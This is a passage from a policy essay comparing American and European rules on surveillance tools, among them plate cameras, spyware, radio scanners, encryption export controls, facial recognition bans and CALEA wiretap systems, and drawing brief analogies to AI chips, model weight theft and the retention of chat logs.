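Local rules face pressure from outside as well as from the agencies they bind. Many American police forces use cameras from Flock Safety, which record the number plates of passing cars, and the company lets departments search one another's data. Some states allow the cameras but forbid police to share the records for immigration enforcement. Under an Illinois law that took effect in 2024, police in other states must promise in writing not to use Illinois data for immigration or abortion cases.

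In June 2025 the Illinois secretary of state, Alexi Giannoulias, announced that outside agencies had run 262 immigration-related searches on Flock cameras in Mount Prospect, a Chicago suburb, between mid-January and April. A Texas sheriff's office had also searched them while looking for a woman who had had an abortion. Flock cut off 47 out-of-state agencies and began blocking searches whose stated reason included certain words. In August Giannoulias's auditors found that Flock had given US Customs and Border Protection access to Illinois data through a pilot programme, and the company suspended its federal pilots.

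Researchers at the University of Washington reported a similar pattern in their state that October. At least eight police departments had shared their camera data directly with the Border Patrol, and the agency appeared to have searched the data of at least ten others that had not knowingly agreed to it.

Auditors found these searches because the system records who searched and what reason they gave. If an officer helping immigration agents types only "investigation", auditors won't notice the search and a filter on forbidden words won't block it, so the totals are minimum counts. The Illinois law also relied on the honesty of police in other states, whose own governments had not forbidden them to help immigration agents.

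Mountain View, California, had even less control over its data. California law bars police from sharing plate records with federal or out-of-state agencies. In early 2026 the city's police department reported that federal agencies had searched data from its cameras in 2024 through a nationwide setting. The department said Flock had enabled the setting without its permission. The police chief had the cameras switched off in February, and the city council then voted to end the contract.

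## What happened when the law banned the surveillance tool itself?

Mountain View finally protected its drivers' data by giving up the cameras. Other lawmakers have started by restricting the tool itself instead of how people use it. Since 1968 they have done this with hidden microphones, radio scanners, encryption software and facial recognition. Unlike the others, encryption protects people from surveillance. The US government restricted its export so that agencies could keep reading foreigners' messages.

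### Hidden microphones and phone spyware

Section 2512, the Wiretap Act's ban on interception devices, covers a device only if its design makes it "primarily useful" for secret interception. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Scope of 18 U.S.C § 2512 Prohibitions* lists devices Congress had in mind in 1968, including a transmitter in a martini olive and microphones disguised as cuff links, staplers and cigarette packs. The directional microphones that broadcasters use at sports events stayed legal, although they can also pick up distant private conversations.

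Whether the ban covers a device depends on its design, whatever the buyer intends. In *Schweihs*, a 1978 case quoted in *United States v. Herring* (OpenJurist), an appeals court held that the ban doesn't cover equipment with ordinary uses, even if someone buys it specifically to eavesdrop. The advertising rule is broader and forbids sellers from promoting any device, however ordinary, as a tool for secret interception. TRAC's notes on the statute show that Congress extended that rule to online advertisements in 2002.

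In the 1990s the government enforced the ban against shops. In April 1995 customs agents raided spy-equipment stores from Southern California to the East Coast after a 17-month undercover investigation, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Smuggling Raids Target Spy Gear Stores* (1995). The largest chain, the Spy Factory, had been selling transmitters hidden in pens, calculators and electrical plugs to anyone who walked in. According to Deseret News' *Guilty pleas close 11 spy shops*, Japanese suppliers got the devices into the country by altering invoices so that shipments worth as much as $10,000 appeared to be worth less than $1,000, the value below which customs officers did not have to check them. In March 1997 the owner pleaded guilty, surrendered the company's assets and closed the last 11 stores.

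The Spy Factory had to ship its goods through customs and sell them in stores, which gave investigators several places to look. Sellers of phone spyware don't have to do either. A jealous husband can download an app, spend a few minutes alone with his wife's phone and then read her messages from his own. GAO's *Smartphone Data* (2016) examined the websites of 40 tracking apps and found that about a third offered to work without the phone owner's knowledge.

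By then federal prosecutors had brought one case against a seller, over StealthGenie, an app that cost $100 to $200 a year and secretly copied calls, texts and web browsing. According to the ABA Journal's *Maker of eavesdropping and surveillance app indicted*, the indictment estimated that more than 65% of the app's users were probably watching a romantic partner. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Pakistani Man Indicted for Selling 'StealthGenie' Spyware App* called the case the first criminal one over the sale of a phone spyware app. The seller pleaded guilty in November 2014, paid a $500,000 fine and handed over the source code, but served no more time in jail.

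The next conviction of a seller came more than 11 years later. Bryan Fleming ran pcTattletale from Michigan and promoted it on YouTube as a way to catch a cheating spouse. According to The Record's *Stalkerware operator pleads guilty in rare prosecution*, Homeland Security Investigations (HSI), part of Immigration and Customs Enforcement, began looking into pcTattletale and more than 100 other websites in June 2021. An agent posed as a marketer and received a banner advertising the "#1 catch a cheater spy app". The agent then posed as a woman who wanted to install the app on her boyfriend's phone, and Fleming offered to help.

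Fleming pleaded guilty in January 2026. Smalley's *First stalkerware maker prosecuted since 2014 receives no jail time* reports that in April a judge fined him $5,000 and gave him no prison time beyond the one day he had already served. CyberScoop's *pcTattleTale stalkerware maker sentence includes fine, supervised release* adds that he will be on supervised release. A subscription covering three devices was priced at $99.99, so about 50 sales would pay the fine. The company closed because of a 2024 data breach that exposed more than 138,000 of its customers.

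### Why are there so few prosecutions?

A state official told GAO that many sellers are overseas, and that a company can change its name, its marketing or the app itself while investigators build a case. Justice Department officials said these cases need technical expertise and compete for resources with terrorism and violent crime cases. Most of the 40 websites were aimed at parents or employers, which makes it harder to show that an app is primarily useful for spying, as the statute requires. Federal courts have also held that a phone's location is not part of the contents of a communication, so an app that only tracks location probably falls outside the ban.

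None of this explains why pcTattletale stayed on sale for so long. Its owner, Fleming, lived in the United States and said publicly what the product was for, and the software secretly recorded video of everything a victim did on a device. He still sold it for at least five years, and the investigation took more than four. For American sellers, low priority is a better explanation than legal difficulty, and penalties like Fleming's give prosecutors little reason to raise the priority.

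The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law, has been more active. In 2021 it banned the company behind the SpyFone app and its chief executive from the surveillance business. Eva Galperin of the Electronic Frontier Foundation told The Record that the lack of criminal cases had helped the market thrive. But she also cited a count of 17 stalkerware products in 2025, down from 20 in 2021. The drop is small, and the count doesn't show how many people use each product.

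Section 2512 exempts officials, so the agency that caught Fleming can lawfully buy much stronger spyware than he sold. The main limit on such purchases is a 2023 executive order that bars federal agencies from buying commercial spyware if it poses a significant security risk or foreign governments are likely to misuse it. Wyoming Public Media's *DHS says ICE has 'no relationship' with spyware maker Paragon Solutions* (2026) reports that ICE signed a contract in 2024 with Paragon, whose Graphite tool can break into a phone without the owner clicking on anything. The Biden administration paused the contract to check it against the order, and the Trump administration revived it in August 2025.

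The contract closed in January 2026, but in April ICE's acting director, Todd Lyons, told members of Congress that he had approved a commercial spyware tool for HSI to use against fentanyl traffickers and foreign terrorist organisations. Lyons himself had certified that the tool complied with the order. The Department of Homeland Security would not tell reporters which tool it was, or whether agents could still get Paragon's products through another company. In July the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee (2026) was still pressing ICE by letter about its $2 million purchase of Graphite, which was awarded without competition. The order restricts a capability and, unusually, applies to the state, but it lets the head of an agency decide whether his own agency complies.

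### Radio scanners

Radio scanners are the closest thing to a direct comparison, because Congress tried a use restriction and then a capability restriction to stop people eavesdropping on mobile phone calls. A scanner steps through radio channels and stops when it finds a signal. Hobbyists and newsrooms use them to follow police and fire crews. Early mobile phones broadcast voices as ordinary analogue radio, so anyone whose scanner covered the right band could hear nearby calls.

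In 1986 Congress made it illegal to intercept mobile calls. The law was hard to enforce because a person listening at home leaves no trace on the call, and neither caller can tell. Six years later Congress restricted the equipment through a provision of the *Telephone Disclosure and Dispute Resolution Act* (1992), which was mainly about premium-rate phone lines. The provision required the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which must approve radio equipment before companies can sell it, to reject scanners that could receive mobile calls or that users could readily alter to do so. Before the ban, more than 22 brands of scanner could receive the calls, according to the House Committee on Commerce's *Wireless Privacy Enhancement Act of 1999* (1999).

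The FCC's *Rules To Further Ensure That Scanning Receivers Do Not Receive Cellular Radio* (1999) reports that the commission stopped approving scanners that could receive cellular calls in April 1993, and that companies had another year to stop making or importing them. People could therefore still buy a new one for about 18 months after Congress acted. Scanners made before the deadline stayed legal to sell and use. Makers could also keep supplying government bodies and phone companies, under the same exemption as in section 2512.

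Owners of newer sets could often undo the restriction. Some manufacturers had blocked the mobile band with a single component, and owners could restore it by clipping one lead. A House subcommittee watched a demonstration of how easy this was in February 1997. RCR Wireless, a trade publication, reported an estimate that owners had modified several hundred thousand of the 10 to 20 million scanners in the country. If that means 300,000 to 500,000, the share was between 1.5% and 5%. The estimate excludes older sets, which needed no modification. The FCC's general counsel said the agency had received only a handful of complaints about people marketing the modifications, and attributed its slow response to its priorities.

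Congress was paying attention by then because of a call on 21 December 1996. House Speaker Newt Gingrich was discussing his ethics case with other Republican leaders, including John Boehner, who had joined from a mobile phone in Florida. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press (1997) reports that a Florida couple, John and Alice Martin, picked up the call on a police scanner. They taped it and gave the tape to Jim McDermott, the senior Democrat on the House Ethics Committee, who passed copies to newspapers. The FBI checked whether anyone had modified the scanner. According to RCR Wireless' *Loophole found in wiretap law*, the Martins each paid a $500 fine for the interception.

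The Martins' case shows how unlikely the 1986 rule was to catch anyone. They had recorded some of the most powerful people in Washington, a newspaper had printed the contents, and they had identified themselves at a news conference. Boehner's lawsuit against McDermott over the disclosure lasted ten years, which few victims could afford, and ended with a judge ordering McDermott to pay more than $1 million, mostly for legal fees. In 2001 the Supreme Court also narrowed the rule on disclosure, holding in *Bartnicki v. Vopper* that a radio host could broadcast an illegally intercepted mobile call about a matter of public concern because he had taken no part in the interception.

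Urgent Communications' *Much ado about wireless telephone privacy* argued that restrictions on receivers stop only casual listeners, who rarely know the people they overhear and soon get bored. The Martins were casual listeners, yet they recognised the voices. The argument is right, though, that serious eavesdroppers had other equipment, such as the Cellmate, a briefcase containing an altered mobile phone, a decoder and a tape recorder, which could follow a particular phone number. Section 2512 covered the Cellmate because it had almost no innocent use. The U.S. Attorney for the Northern District of California announced a conviction for selling one to a private buyer (*Gilbert Walz convicted for conspiracy*, 1997). The Spy Factory and foreign governments had also been customers.

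In 1999 the FCC closed several loopholes. The old definition of a scanner began at four channels, so some makers had been selling scanners that checked fewer. The new rules covered any set that switched between two or more. The agency also wanted to stop others from passing scanners off as test equipment. The rules required makers to build scanners so that an attempt to modify one would probably break it, and they treated modifying even a single set as manufacturing. The House committee wanted to extend the ban to newer kinds of mobile service, but its bill never became law.

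Meanwhile, phone companies were replacing analogue networks with digital ones. A digital phone sends a voice as coded data, usually encrypted, which an ordinary scanner plays as noise. The House Committee on Commerce put the price of a scanner for analogue calls at $200 and that of equipment for digital calls at $10,000 to $30,000. The FCC decided to let carriers stop providing analogue service after a five-year transition (FCC, 2004). That transition ended in 2008, but the scanner ban still stood in the FCC's *Scanning receivers and frequency converters used with scanning receivers* (2019), long after the calls it protected had disappeared.

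The restriction on equipment seems to have done more than the 1986 rule. New scanners had to block the mobile band, which deterred anyone unwilling to open one up and modify it, while the 1986 rule depended on detecting eavesdropping, which leaves no trace. Nobody measured how many people listened before and after the ban, so this is a judgment about enforcement rather than an estimate of calls protected. A change in the phones themselves later stopped people from listening with scanners, which neither rule had managed, but it didn't keep out the state. Police later bought cell-site simulators, which imitate a phone mast so that nearby phones connect to them, and the exemption for officials kept those purchases legal.

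### Encryption

The Congressional Research Service (2001) listed encryption and mobile phones among the hardest issues in wiretap law. While digital networks were stopping people with scanners from listening to calls, the government was trying to slow the spread of strong encryption abroad. American law classed encryption software as a weapon, and exporting it required a licence from the State Department, though Americans could use any encryption within the United States.

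The strength of encryption depends largely on the length of its key, the secret number that unlocks a message. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys. In the early 1990s companies could easily get permission to export software with 40-bit keys, which allow about 1.1 trillion possibilities. In January 1997 a Berkeley student found one by trying keys on about 250 computers for three and a half hours. Netscape's browser for American customers used 128-bit keys. There are about 3 × 10^26 times as many of these, so the same computers would have needed more than 10^23 years to find one.

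A licence system can stop a company from shipping a product, but it is much less effective against a file that anyone can copy. In 1991 Phil Zimmermann, a programmer in Colorado, released Pretty Good Privacy, a free program for encrypting e-mail, and copies soon appeared abroad. Federal prosecutors investigated him for about three years and closed the case in January 1996 without charging him. By then MIT Press had published the program's source code as a book, which the export rules allowed, so a reader in another country could scan the pages and rebuild the program.

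The State Department applied the same distinction to Philip Karn, an engineer who asked whether he could export the textbook *Applied Cryptography*. It said he could send the book abroad but needed a licence for a disk containing the same source code. A federal judge dismissed Karn's challenge in 1996. Another judge ruled for Daniel Bernstein in his free-speech case that year, and his win on appeal in 1999 made the controls look legally fragile. In April 2000 another appeals court also treated source code as speech, in a case brought by Peter Junger, an Ohio law professor who wanted to post encryption programs on his website. The government had already relaxed the rules by then, so the court decisions probably added to the pressure but did not end the controls on their own.

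In April 1993 the Clinton administration had offered an alternative, the Clipper chip. The NSA designed it to encrypt phone calls strongly while letting investigators listen. The government split each chip's unique key into halves and gave them to two different agencies. An official with legal authority for a wiretap could collect both halves and decrypt the call. Each call also carried a short block of data identifying the chip that made it, and the receiving chip would not work without a valid block.

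In 1994 Matthew Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found that a caller could get the Clipper chip to accept a fake block of data that would not lead investigators to the right key. The chip tested the block with a 16-bit checksum, which has only 65,536 possible values, so a caller could try random blocks until one passed. Blaze estimated that this would take about 42 minutes on average. A more basic problem was that nobody had to buy Clipper. Foreign customers had little reason to choose a phone whose keys the American government held, and few Americans outside government wanted one either.

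The administration relaxed its export controls in stages. At the end of 1996 it moved commercial encryption from the State Department to the Commerce Department and allowed exports of 56-bit products by companies that promised to develop ways for the authorities to recover keys. In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation broke a 56-bit key in less than three days with a machine that cost under $250,000. Foreign companies were also selling encryption that American companies could not export. A 1999 survey at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 other countries. In January 2000 the government let companies export most retail encryption of any strength after a single review, and let people publish encryption source code online if they notified officials.

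The controls did have some effect. Software companies disliked maintaining two versions of every product, and many customers abroad used the weaker one for years, which gave the NSA roughly a decade of easier access. The controls worked much better on large companies, which had products to license and reputations to protect, than on individuals with a copy of Zimmermann's program. They also did lasting harm. In 2015 researchers showed that attackers could make some browsers and websites use the old export-strength keys, which many systems still supported 15 years after anyone needed them.

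The exporters and the government also shared some interests. Banks and online shops needed strong encryption to protect payments, and officials who worried about crime had reasons to want it too. The export controls weakened everyone's security to keep some people's messages readable, so they were bound to lose support as more of the economy moved online. By 1999, a House bill to lift them had more than 250 sponsors.

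### Facial recognition in cities

Bans on facial recognition restrict the police, whereas in the scanner and encryption cases the state restricted other people. The software compares a face with a database of labelled photographs. Police can use it after a crime, to identify someone in a video, or live, by having cameras check everyone who passes against a list.

In May 2019, San Francisco voted eight to one to forbid its own departments to obtain, keep or use facial recognition, the first such ban in a big American city. The ordinance also covers information from someone else's system, evidently because the drafters foresaw that police might turn to outside systems. Private businesses and federal officers may still use the technology.

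Police in San Francisco and Austin still got facial recognition results through other agencies. The Washington Post reported in May 2024 that San Francisco officers had asked outside agencies to run at least five searches since the city's ban, none of which produced a match. The department acknowledged that the requests broke the ordinance, but the city did not penalize it. In Austin, Texas, which restricted the technology in 2020, officers had received the results of at least 13 searches from police in Leander, a smaller city nearby. An officer can request such a search by e-mailing a photograph to a colleague at another agency, and an auditor cannot find it if neither of them records it.

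Even so, five known requests in about five years is a small number. New York's police, who face no such ban, handled 9,850 requests for facial recognition searches in 2019. At the same rate per resident, San Francisco would have made about 1,000 a year. The comparison is rough because the forces differ and some of San Francisco's requests may be unknown. But it suggests that the ban stopped most searches while doing little to stop an officer determined to get one. There is no firm evidence that a ban held completely in any city. Such evidence would require records of what officers asked every other agency, and ordinances rarely make those agencies keep any.

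New Orleans also began with a ban, in December 2020. Nineteen months later, as murders rose and the mayor and police chief pressed for the technology, the city council replaced the ban with a use restriction. Under the new ordinance, officers could request a facial recognition search to identify a suspect in a violent crime. Examiners at a state intelligence centre had to run the search, and the police had to report their searches to the council. It did not allow the police to use facial recognition for live surveillance.

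Officers made little use of the official route. Politico reported in October 2023 that the state centre had run 15 searches for them in roughly the first ten months. Nine found no match, and three of the six matches were wrong. The searches led to one arrest.

Project NOLA, a private non-profit, runs a large network of crime cameras in New Orleans, more than 200 of which could recognise faces. From early 2023, these cameras checked passers-by against a list of wanted people and sent alerts to police officers' phones, contributing to at least 34 arrests. The police left these cases out of their reports to the council and did not mention the technology in many arrest reports. The police superintendent, Anne Kirkpatrick, suspended the alerts in April 2025 while her department reviewed whether they were legal. The Washington Post revealed the system the following month.

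Her decision bound her officers but not Project NOLA, which still owned its cameras and could help other agencies. In May 2025, after ten men escaped from the New Orleans jail, Project NOLA's system helped the state police find one of them. Residents who wanted violent offenders caught had a reasonable argument for permitting this. The ordinance let them make that argument publicly by asking the council for an exception, but her officers had used a private network instead.

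### Which feature explains the results?

The table splits the interception devices in two, because section 2512 worked differently against microphones and apps.

| Tool | Makers and suppliers | Ease of copying | Innocent uses | Was the enforcer exempt? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden microphones | Few open sellers | Hard | Few | Yes | Largest shop chain closed |
| Phone spyware | Many, often abroad | Easy | Some, for parents and employers | Yes | Two sellers convicted in 12 years |
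| Scanners | More than 22 brands | Hard, but easy to modify | Many | Yes | New supply cut; old sets remained |
| Encryption software | Hundreds worldwide | Very easy | Nearly all | Yes | Slowed companies, then mostly lifted |
| Facial recognition | Many, plus agencies willing to search | No copy needed | Some | No, the ban bound the police | Fewer searches, but police borrowed access |

Innocent uses help explain why lawmakers accepted some bans and abandoned others. Millions of customers needed encryption, while nobody campaigned to keep the martini olive transmitter legal. Innocent uses don't explain enforcement very well, since pcTattletale had few of them and still sold openly for years. The number of makers matters more to enforcement. The FCC could check a few dozen scanner brands before their products reached shops, but no agency could check everyone who might write encryption software.

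The best single explanation for why some bans worked better than others is how easily people could get the tool from a source the ban didn't cover. The most common reason they could was that the tool was easy to copy, but police in San Francisco and New Orleans instead asked someone else to run the search or accepted someone else's alerts. Microphones and spyware provide the clearest evidence, because the same statute applied to both, with the same exemptions and maximum penalty. Microphones, which had to pass through customs, were easier to suppress than spyware, which people downloaded. AI chips, which are now under US export controls, resemble the microphones in this respect, and published model weights resemble Zimmermann's program.

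Even that comparison may partly reflect how hard officials enforced the law. Customs agents spent 17 months on the spy shops and treated smuggling as a priority, while prosecutors gave spyware little attention for most of the following decades. If prosecutors had pursued app sellers as hard, the difference might have been smaller.

The effect of exempting the enforcer is harder to judge. Where officials were exempt, they had no reason to evade the rule, although their purchases helped keep manufacturers of interception equipment in business. In the cities, the police were expected to enforce rules that also applied to them, and they broke those rules without penalty. But facial recognition also differs from the other tools in its age, its supply and who wrote the rules, so it's impossible to tell from the cities which difference mattered.

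Four cases are too few to decide between four or five competing explanations. All of them are American, and they overlap, since the digital phones that ended the scanner problem relied on the technology that the export rules were holding back. Failures are also more likely to be recorded than successes. A search that an officer asks someone else to run can become a newspaper story, but there is no record of a search that an officer never requested or a bug that a shop never stocked.

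## What harm can a capability do when its owner obeys the rules?

A use restriction binds whoever lawfully holds a capability, so it doesn't stop a thief or, in Kerr's subway example, whoever finds the lost laptop. American phone companies have faced this risk in practice since 1994, when Congress required them to build wiretapping into their networks.

### Wiretaps built into the phone network

The U.S. Congress feared that digital technology would leave police with court orders they couldn't carry out, so it passed the *Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act* (1994). The act is the opposite of a capability restriction because it requires private companies to have a capability. If an agent brings a court order for one customer, the company must be able to pick out that customer's calls, copy them as they happen and send them to the government without the customer noticing. In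 2005 the FCC extended the duty from phone companies to broadband and internet phone services. A company doesn't have to decrypt a customer's messages unless it supplied the encryption and holds the key.

Section 105 of CALEA adds a use restriction. A tap inside the company's switching premises may start only with a court order or other lawful authority, and a company employee has to switch it on. But this safeguard depends on the company controlling its own switches.

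### The Athens wiretaps

In August 2004, just before the Athens Olympics, intruders secretly installed software in three of Vodafone Greece's telephone exchanges. The software used the exchanges' own interception function to copy the calls of about 100 people to phones the intruders controlled. *The Athens Affair*, by Prevelakis and Spinellis, lists among the targets the prime minister, Costas Karamanlis, and his wife, the ministers of defence, foreign affairs and justice, the mayor of Athens, peace activists and an employee of the American embassy.

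The taps ran for about seven months, and Vodafone discovered them by accident. Some text messages failed in January 2005, the company asked its supplier, Ericsson, to find out why, and in March Ericsson reported the hidden software. Vodafone's chief executive had it removed at once, which probably warned the intruders. The next day Costas Tsalikidis, who ran the company's network planning, died in an apparent suicide. Prevelakis and Spinellis write that nobody had established that he was involved. A Greek regulator fined Vodafone €76 million in December 2006. In 2015 Greek authorities issued an arrest warrant for an American intelligence officer suspected of involvement, who had worked at the American embassy.

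At the time of the taps, Vodafone had not bought Ericsson's lawful interception option, but an upgrade in early 2003 had included the underlying code. Vodafone therefore had the dangerous part of the system but lacked the program for managing taps, which would have helped it notice misuse by keeping a list of authorised taps for auditors to compare with the active ones.

Experts drew two lessons from the Greek phone-tapping case. Bellovin, in *The Greek Cellphone Tapping Scandal* (2007), stressed careful logs and procedures. Spinellis, in *A Phone Exchange Rootkit*, notes that Matt Blaze, who had found the flaw in the Clipper chip, saw the case as evidence that built-in interception attracts abuse, and that Bellovin agreed. Better records might have exposed the taps sooner, but they would not have stopped the first calls from leaking, and the intruders had worked to stay out of the records.

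### Salt Typhoon

In autumn 2024 *The Wall Street Journal* reported that hackers backed by the Chinese government, a group Microsoft calls Salt Typhoon, had broken into American phone and internet companies. In November the FBI and CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, confirmed that the hackers had stolen customers' call records and intercepted the private communications of a small number of people, mostly in government or politics. They had also copied information that American law enforcement had requested under court orders.

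The known scale has grown since then. In December 2024, Nextgov/FCW's *Chinese telecom espionage began with ‘much broader’ aims, officials say* reported that about 80 providers worldwide were affected and cited media reports of some 150 high-value targets, including people close to Donald Trump. By August 2026, SC Media's *T-Mobile cybersecurity staff cut cable to expel Chinese hackers* described hundreds of compromised companies. T-Mobile largely escaped because its security staff found the intruders early and physically cut the cable to an infected system.

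People disagree about how much CALEA was to blame. EPIC, the privacy group, wrote that the hack succeeded by exploiting the interception systems the law required. In December 2024, a senior FBI official told reporters that the hackers did reach those systems but did not always enter through them, and that at two companies they had explored other parts of the network first. The Congressional Research Service's *Salt Typhoon Hacks of Telecommunications Companies and Federal Response Implications* (2025) noted the next month that the government had not publicly identified the systems involved. The FBI has an interest in defending wiretaps, but its account rests on forensic evidence, and investigators have not confirmed EPIC's stronger claim.

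If the FBI is right, the hackers could have stolen many of the call records even if Congress had never passed CALEA. But the interception systems could show them whom the United States was watching. CALEA systems also handle some FISA orders against suspected foreign agents, although the official would not say which FISA systems the hackers reached. A foreign intelligence service that learns the FBI is monitoring one of its spies can bring the spy home.

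The FBI later lost data of this kind from its own network. In February 2026 it noticed unusual activity in a system that stores records of whom its targets call. Nextgov/FCW's *Suspected Chinese breach of FBI system exposed surveillance targets’ phone numbers* (2026) reported that the intruders had probably obtained targets' numbers, though it could not confirm that the intruders were Chinese. According to Bloomberg's *FBI Calls Breach of Sensitive Agency Networks a ‘Major Incident’* (2026), the system also held personal details of people under investigation. Courts may have approved the collection of all of these records, and agents may have handled them properly.

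### Does a rule on wiretaps cover burglars?

Within days of the first reports about wiretap systems, experts quoted in Nextgov/FCW's *It’s time to rethink how wiretaps work after Chinese hack, experts say* (2024) called on regulators to reconsider CALEA. In January 2025, five days before President Trump took office, the FCC tried to use the act itself to improve security. It ruled that because section 105 allowed only authorised taps, companies had to protect their networks against unlawful interception by anyone. Companies would probably have had to adopt basic measures such as using stronger passwords and promptly fixing known flaws.

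That November, a new FCC majority withdrew the ruling. In *Protecting the Nation's Communications Systems from Cybersecurity Threats* (2025), it argued that section 105 covers only live interception within a company's switching premises, and that the commission couldn't enforce the section until it made detailed rules. The majority preferred voluntary commitments from the companies. Commissioner Anna Gomez dissented, calling these "handshake agreements" that would not stop hackers working for a state.

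Gomez's reading is plausible for the switches, because an intruder who starts a tap there does so without lawful authority. The majority's reading fits the words better for the rest of the network. But at two companies the hackers came from the rest of the network, so a duty that ends at the switching premises would not have covered their route. Congress wrote section 105 mainly to control how taps begin, and it works poorly as a rule against network intrusions.

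Secrecy made the weakness harder to fix. *US Was Warned of Telecoms Risk Years Before Salt Typhoon Hack* (Gallagher, 2026) reports that CISA commissioned a study in 2022 that found "major structural vulnerabilities" in the country's phone networks, then withheld it for four years. Senator Wyden argues that publication would have given Congress time to require security standards and prevent the hacks. That is uncertain, because two former officials said the hackers did not get in through a phone-signalling weakness that the study had identified.

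The hacks also changed the government's advice. EPIC notes that the FBI recommended that Americans switch from ordinary text messages to end-to-end encrypted ones, which only the sender and recipient can read. This encryption limits both what a thief can take from a phone company and what the company can give the police.

A usage policy for an AI model is just as weak against theft. A company enforces its policy by screening requests and closing accounts, and neither works on someone who has copied the weights and runs them elsewhere. In February 2023 Meta offered its LLaMA model to approved researchers for non-commercial use, and within about a week someone had posted the weights online. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a RAND report by Nevo and colleagues, describes 38 ways an attacker might steal a model. The report deals with theft directly, but the comparison with wiretap systems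 is an inference. Stolen weights are worse in one respect, because a developer can't switch off a stolen copy, whereas Vodafone ended the Athens taps by removing the software.

### Is it harmful just to keep the data?

Europe's two main courts on the subject agree that keeping the records interferes with people's privacy even if nobody steals them and no official misuses them. The courts disagree about when a government can justify the interference.

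In 2006 the European Union required phone and internet companies to keep records of who contacted whom, when and from where, for between six months and two years, in case the police needed them. The EU Court of Justice struck down that law in *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014). It held that requiring companies to keep the records interfered with people's privacy, even if the information wasn't sensitive and nobody had suffered from its storage, and that police access was a further interference.

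The court reasoned that such records, taken together, allow very precise conclusions about a person's habits, movements and friendships. It also thought that people who know about the storage are likely to feel constantly watched. The law covered practically everyone in Europe, including people with no connection to any crime. The judges also objected to the law's weak limits on police access, so the ruling did not rest on storage alone.

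Governments kept looking for exceptions, and the court gradually allowed some. In *La Quadrature du Net* (2020), it still refused to let states order general retention to fight crime. But it accepted general retention for a limited period when a state faces a serious threat to national security, provided that a court or independent body can review the order. It also let states require companies to keep everyone's IP addresses, which identify internet connections, to fight serious crime. In 2024 it allowed this even for offences such as illegal downloading, if companies store the addresses separately so that nobody can use them to build a profile of a person.

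The exception for national security soon became routine in France. In 2021 the country's highest administrative court decided that the terrorist threat was serious enough to justify general retention, and the government began renewing its order each year.

Police can't know in advance whose records they will need, which is a good argument against the court's approach. In 2015 an Irish jury convicted Graham Dwyer of murdering Elaine O'Hara, partly on phone records that companies had kept since before anyone suspected him. The EU court ruled on his challenge in 2022. It held that even a crime this serious could not justify keeping everyone's records, and suggested keeping records for particular groups or places instead. That would not have helped in a case like Dwyer's, and choosing high-crime districts could subject their residents to more surveillance than other people. The Irish courts still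 upheld his conviction.

It is harder to show that general data retention helps police solve many more crimes overall. After Germany's constitutional court struck down the national data retention law in 2010, researchers at the Max Planck Institute in Freiburg looked for a change in the share of crimes the police solved. They found no sign of one, although crime statistics are too coarse to rule out an effect in particular cases.

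The European Court of Human Rights, which applies a separate human rights treaty and whose rulings bind Britain too, took a different approach in *Big Brother Watch v. United Kingdom* (2021). Campaigners and journalists had challenged the British practice of collecting messages in bulk from internet cables, which Snowden had exposed. The court divided the practice into four stages:

- collecting the messages and storing them briefly
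- searching them by computer, for instance for an e-mail address
- having analysts read the results
- keeping the results and sharing them

The court thought the intrusion grows with each stage. This closely resembles Kerr's argument that the danger rises once an official can see the data. The court accepted bulk collection because agencies sometimes have to find threats they don't yet know about, and watching only known suspects won't reveal those. But it required a body independent of the government to approve the collection, the agency to justify each stage, and outside supervisors to be able to review the work afterwards.

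Britain lost the case over three details: a minister had approved the warrants instead of an independent body, the applications hadn't described the kinds of search terms analysts would use, and analysts hadn't needed prior approval to search for a particular person.

Judge Paulo Pinto de Albuquerque, who dissented in part, thought the court had opened the way to an electronic Big Brother in Europe. The most serious weakness in the majority's approach is that all its safeguards are instructions to the lawful holder or its supervisors. They don't bind anyone who breaks in, and they work only if the agency tells its supervisors the truth, which the NSA took almost three years to do about its phone-records programme.

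The same court gave that danger more weight in *Podchasov v. Russia* (2024). Russia had ordered the messaging service Telegram to help its security service read encrypted messages. The court ruled against Russia, partly because a way around the encryption would weaken it for every user, and criminals could exploit that weakness too.

The two courts judged somewhat different things, since the EU rulings mostly concern records that companies keep for the police, while *Big Brother Watch* concerned an intelligence agency. Still, the EU court's approach protects people against more kinds of harm, because nobody can steal or misuse a record that doesn't exist. But without those records, some investigations will fail for lack of evidence. The Greek authorities investigating the Athens taps had this problem on a small scale, because Vodafone had routinely destroyed the visitor books for one exchange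 and an upgrade had wiped some access logs.

AI companies hold records that are more revealing than call logs. In May 2025 a federal judge hearing *The New York Times*' copyright case against OpenAI ordered the company to preserve ChatGPT conversations it would otherwise have deleted, and the order applied to new conversations until September. OpenAI was obeying the law, and users who had deleted their conversations could do nothing about it. Earlier, in January 2025, the security firm Wiz found a database belonging to the Chinese company DeepSeek open to anyone on the internet, with more than a million log entries that included chat histories. Applying the EU court's reasoning to such logs is an inference, because its rulings concern records that governments make companies keep. But the court worried about what outsiders could deduce from a list of contacts, and chat logs often record what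 a person was thinking.

### What if someone else takes over?

In August 1975 Senator Church went on television to discuss what his committee had learned about the NSA. He warned that if a dictator ever took power, the agency's technology would leave Americans "no place to hide", though he did not accuse the officials of the day of planning this. He worried that a new leader could replace officials and rewrite orders within days, while the equipment and files would remain.

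In Afghanistan, for example, American forces and the Afghan government spent years collecting fingerprints and iris scans to identify insurgents and to stop officers from claiming pay for soldiers who didn't exist. When the Taliban took Kabul in August 2021, they gained control of many of these biometric systems. *MIT Technology Review* reported that the payroll database alone held about half a million records on soldiers and police, including details of their families. The Taliban had no reason to keep any promises the old government had made about that data.

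An ordinary election can also change how a government uses old data. Kerr chose American tax returns as his example of records that stay with one agency. Many immigrants without legal status file returns, and for years the tax authority assured them that it protected the information. In April 2025 the Trump administration signed an agreement to share taxpayers' addresses with immigration officers, and that summer the tax authority handed over about 47,000 addresses. In November a federal judge blocked further sharing as probably illegal. The statute protecting tax records had not changed, but by the time the judge enforced it, the immigration officers already had the addresses.

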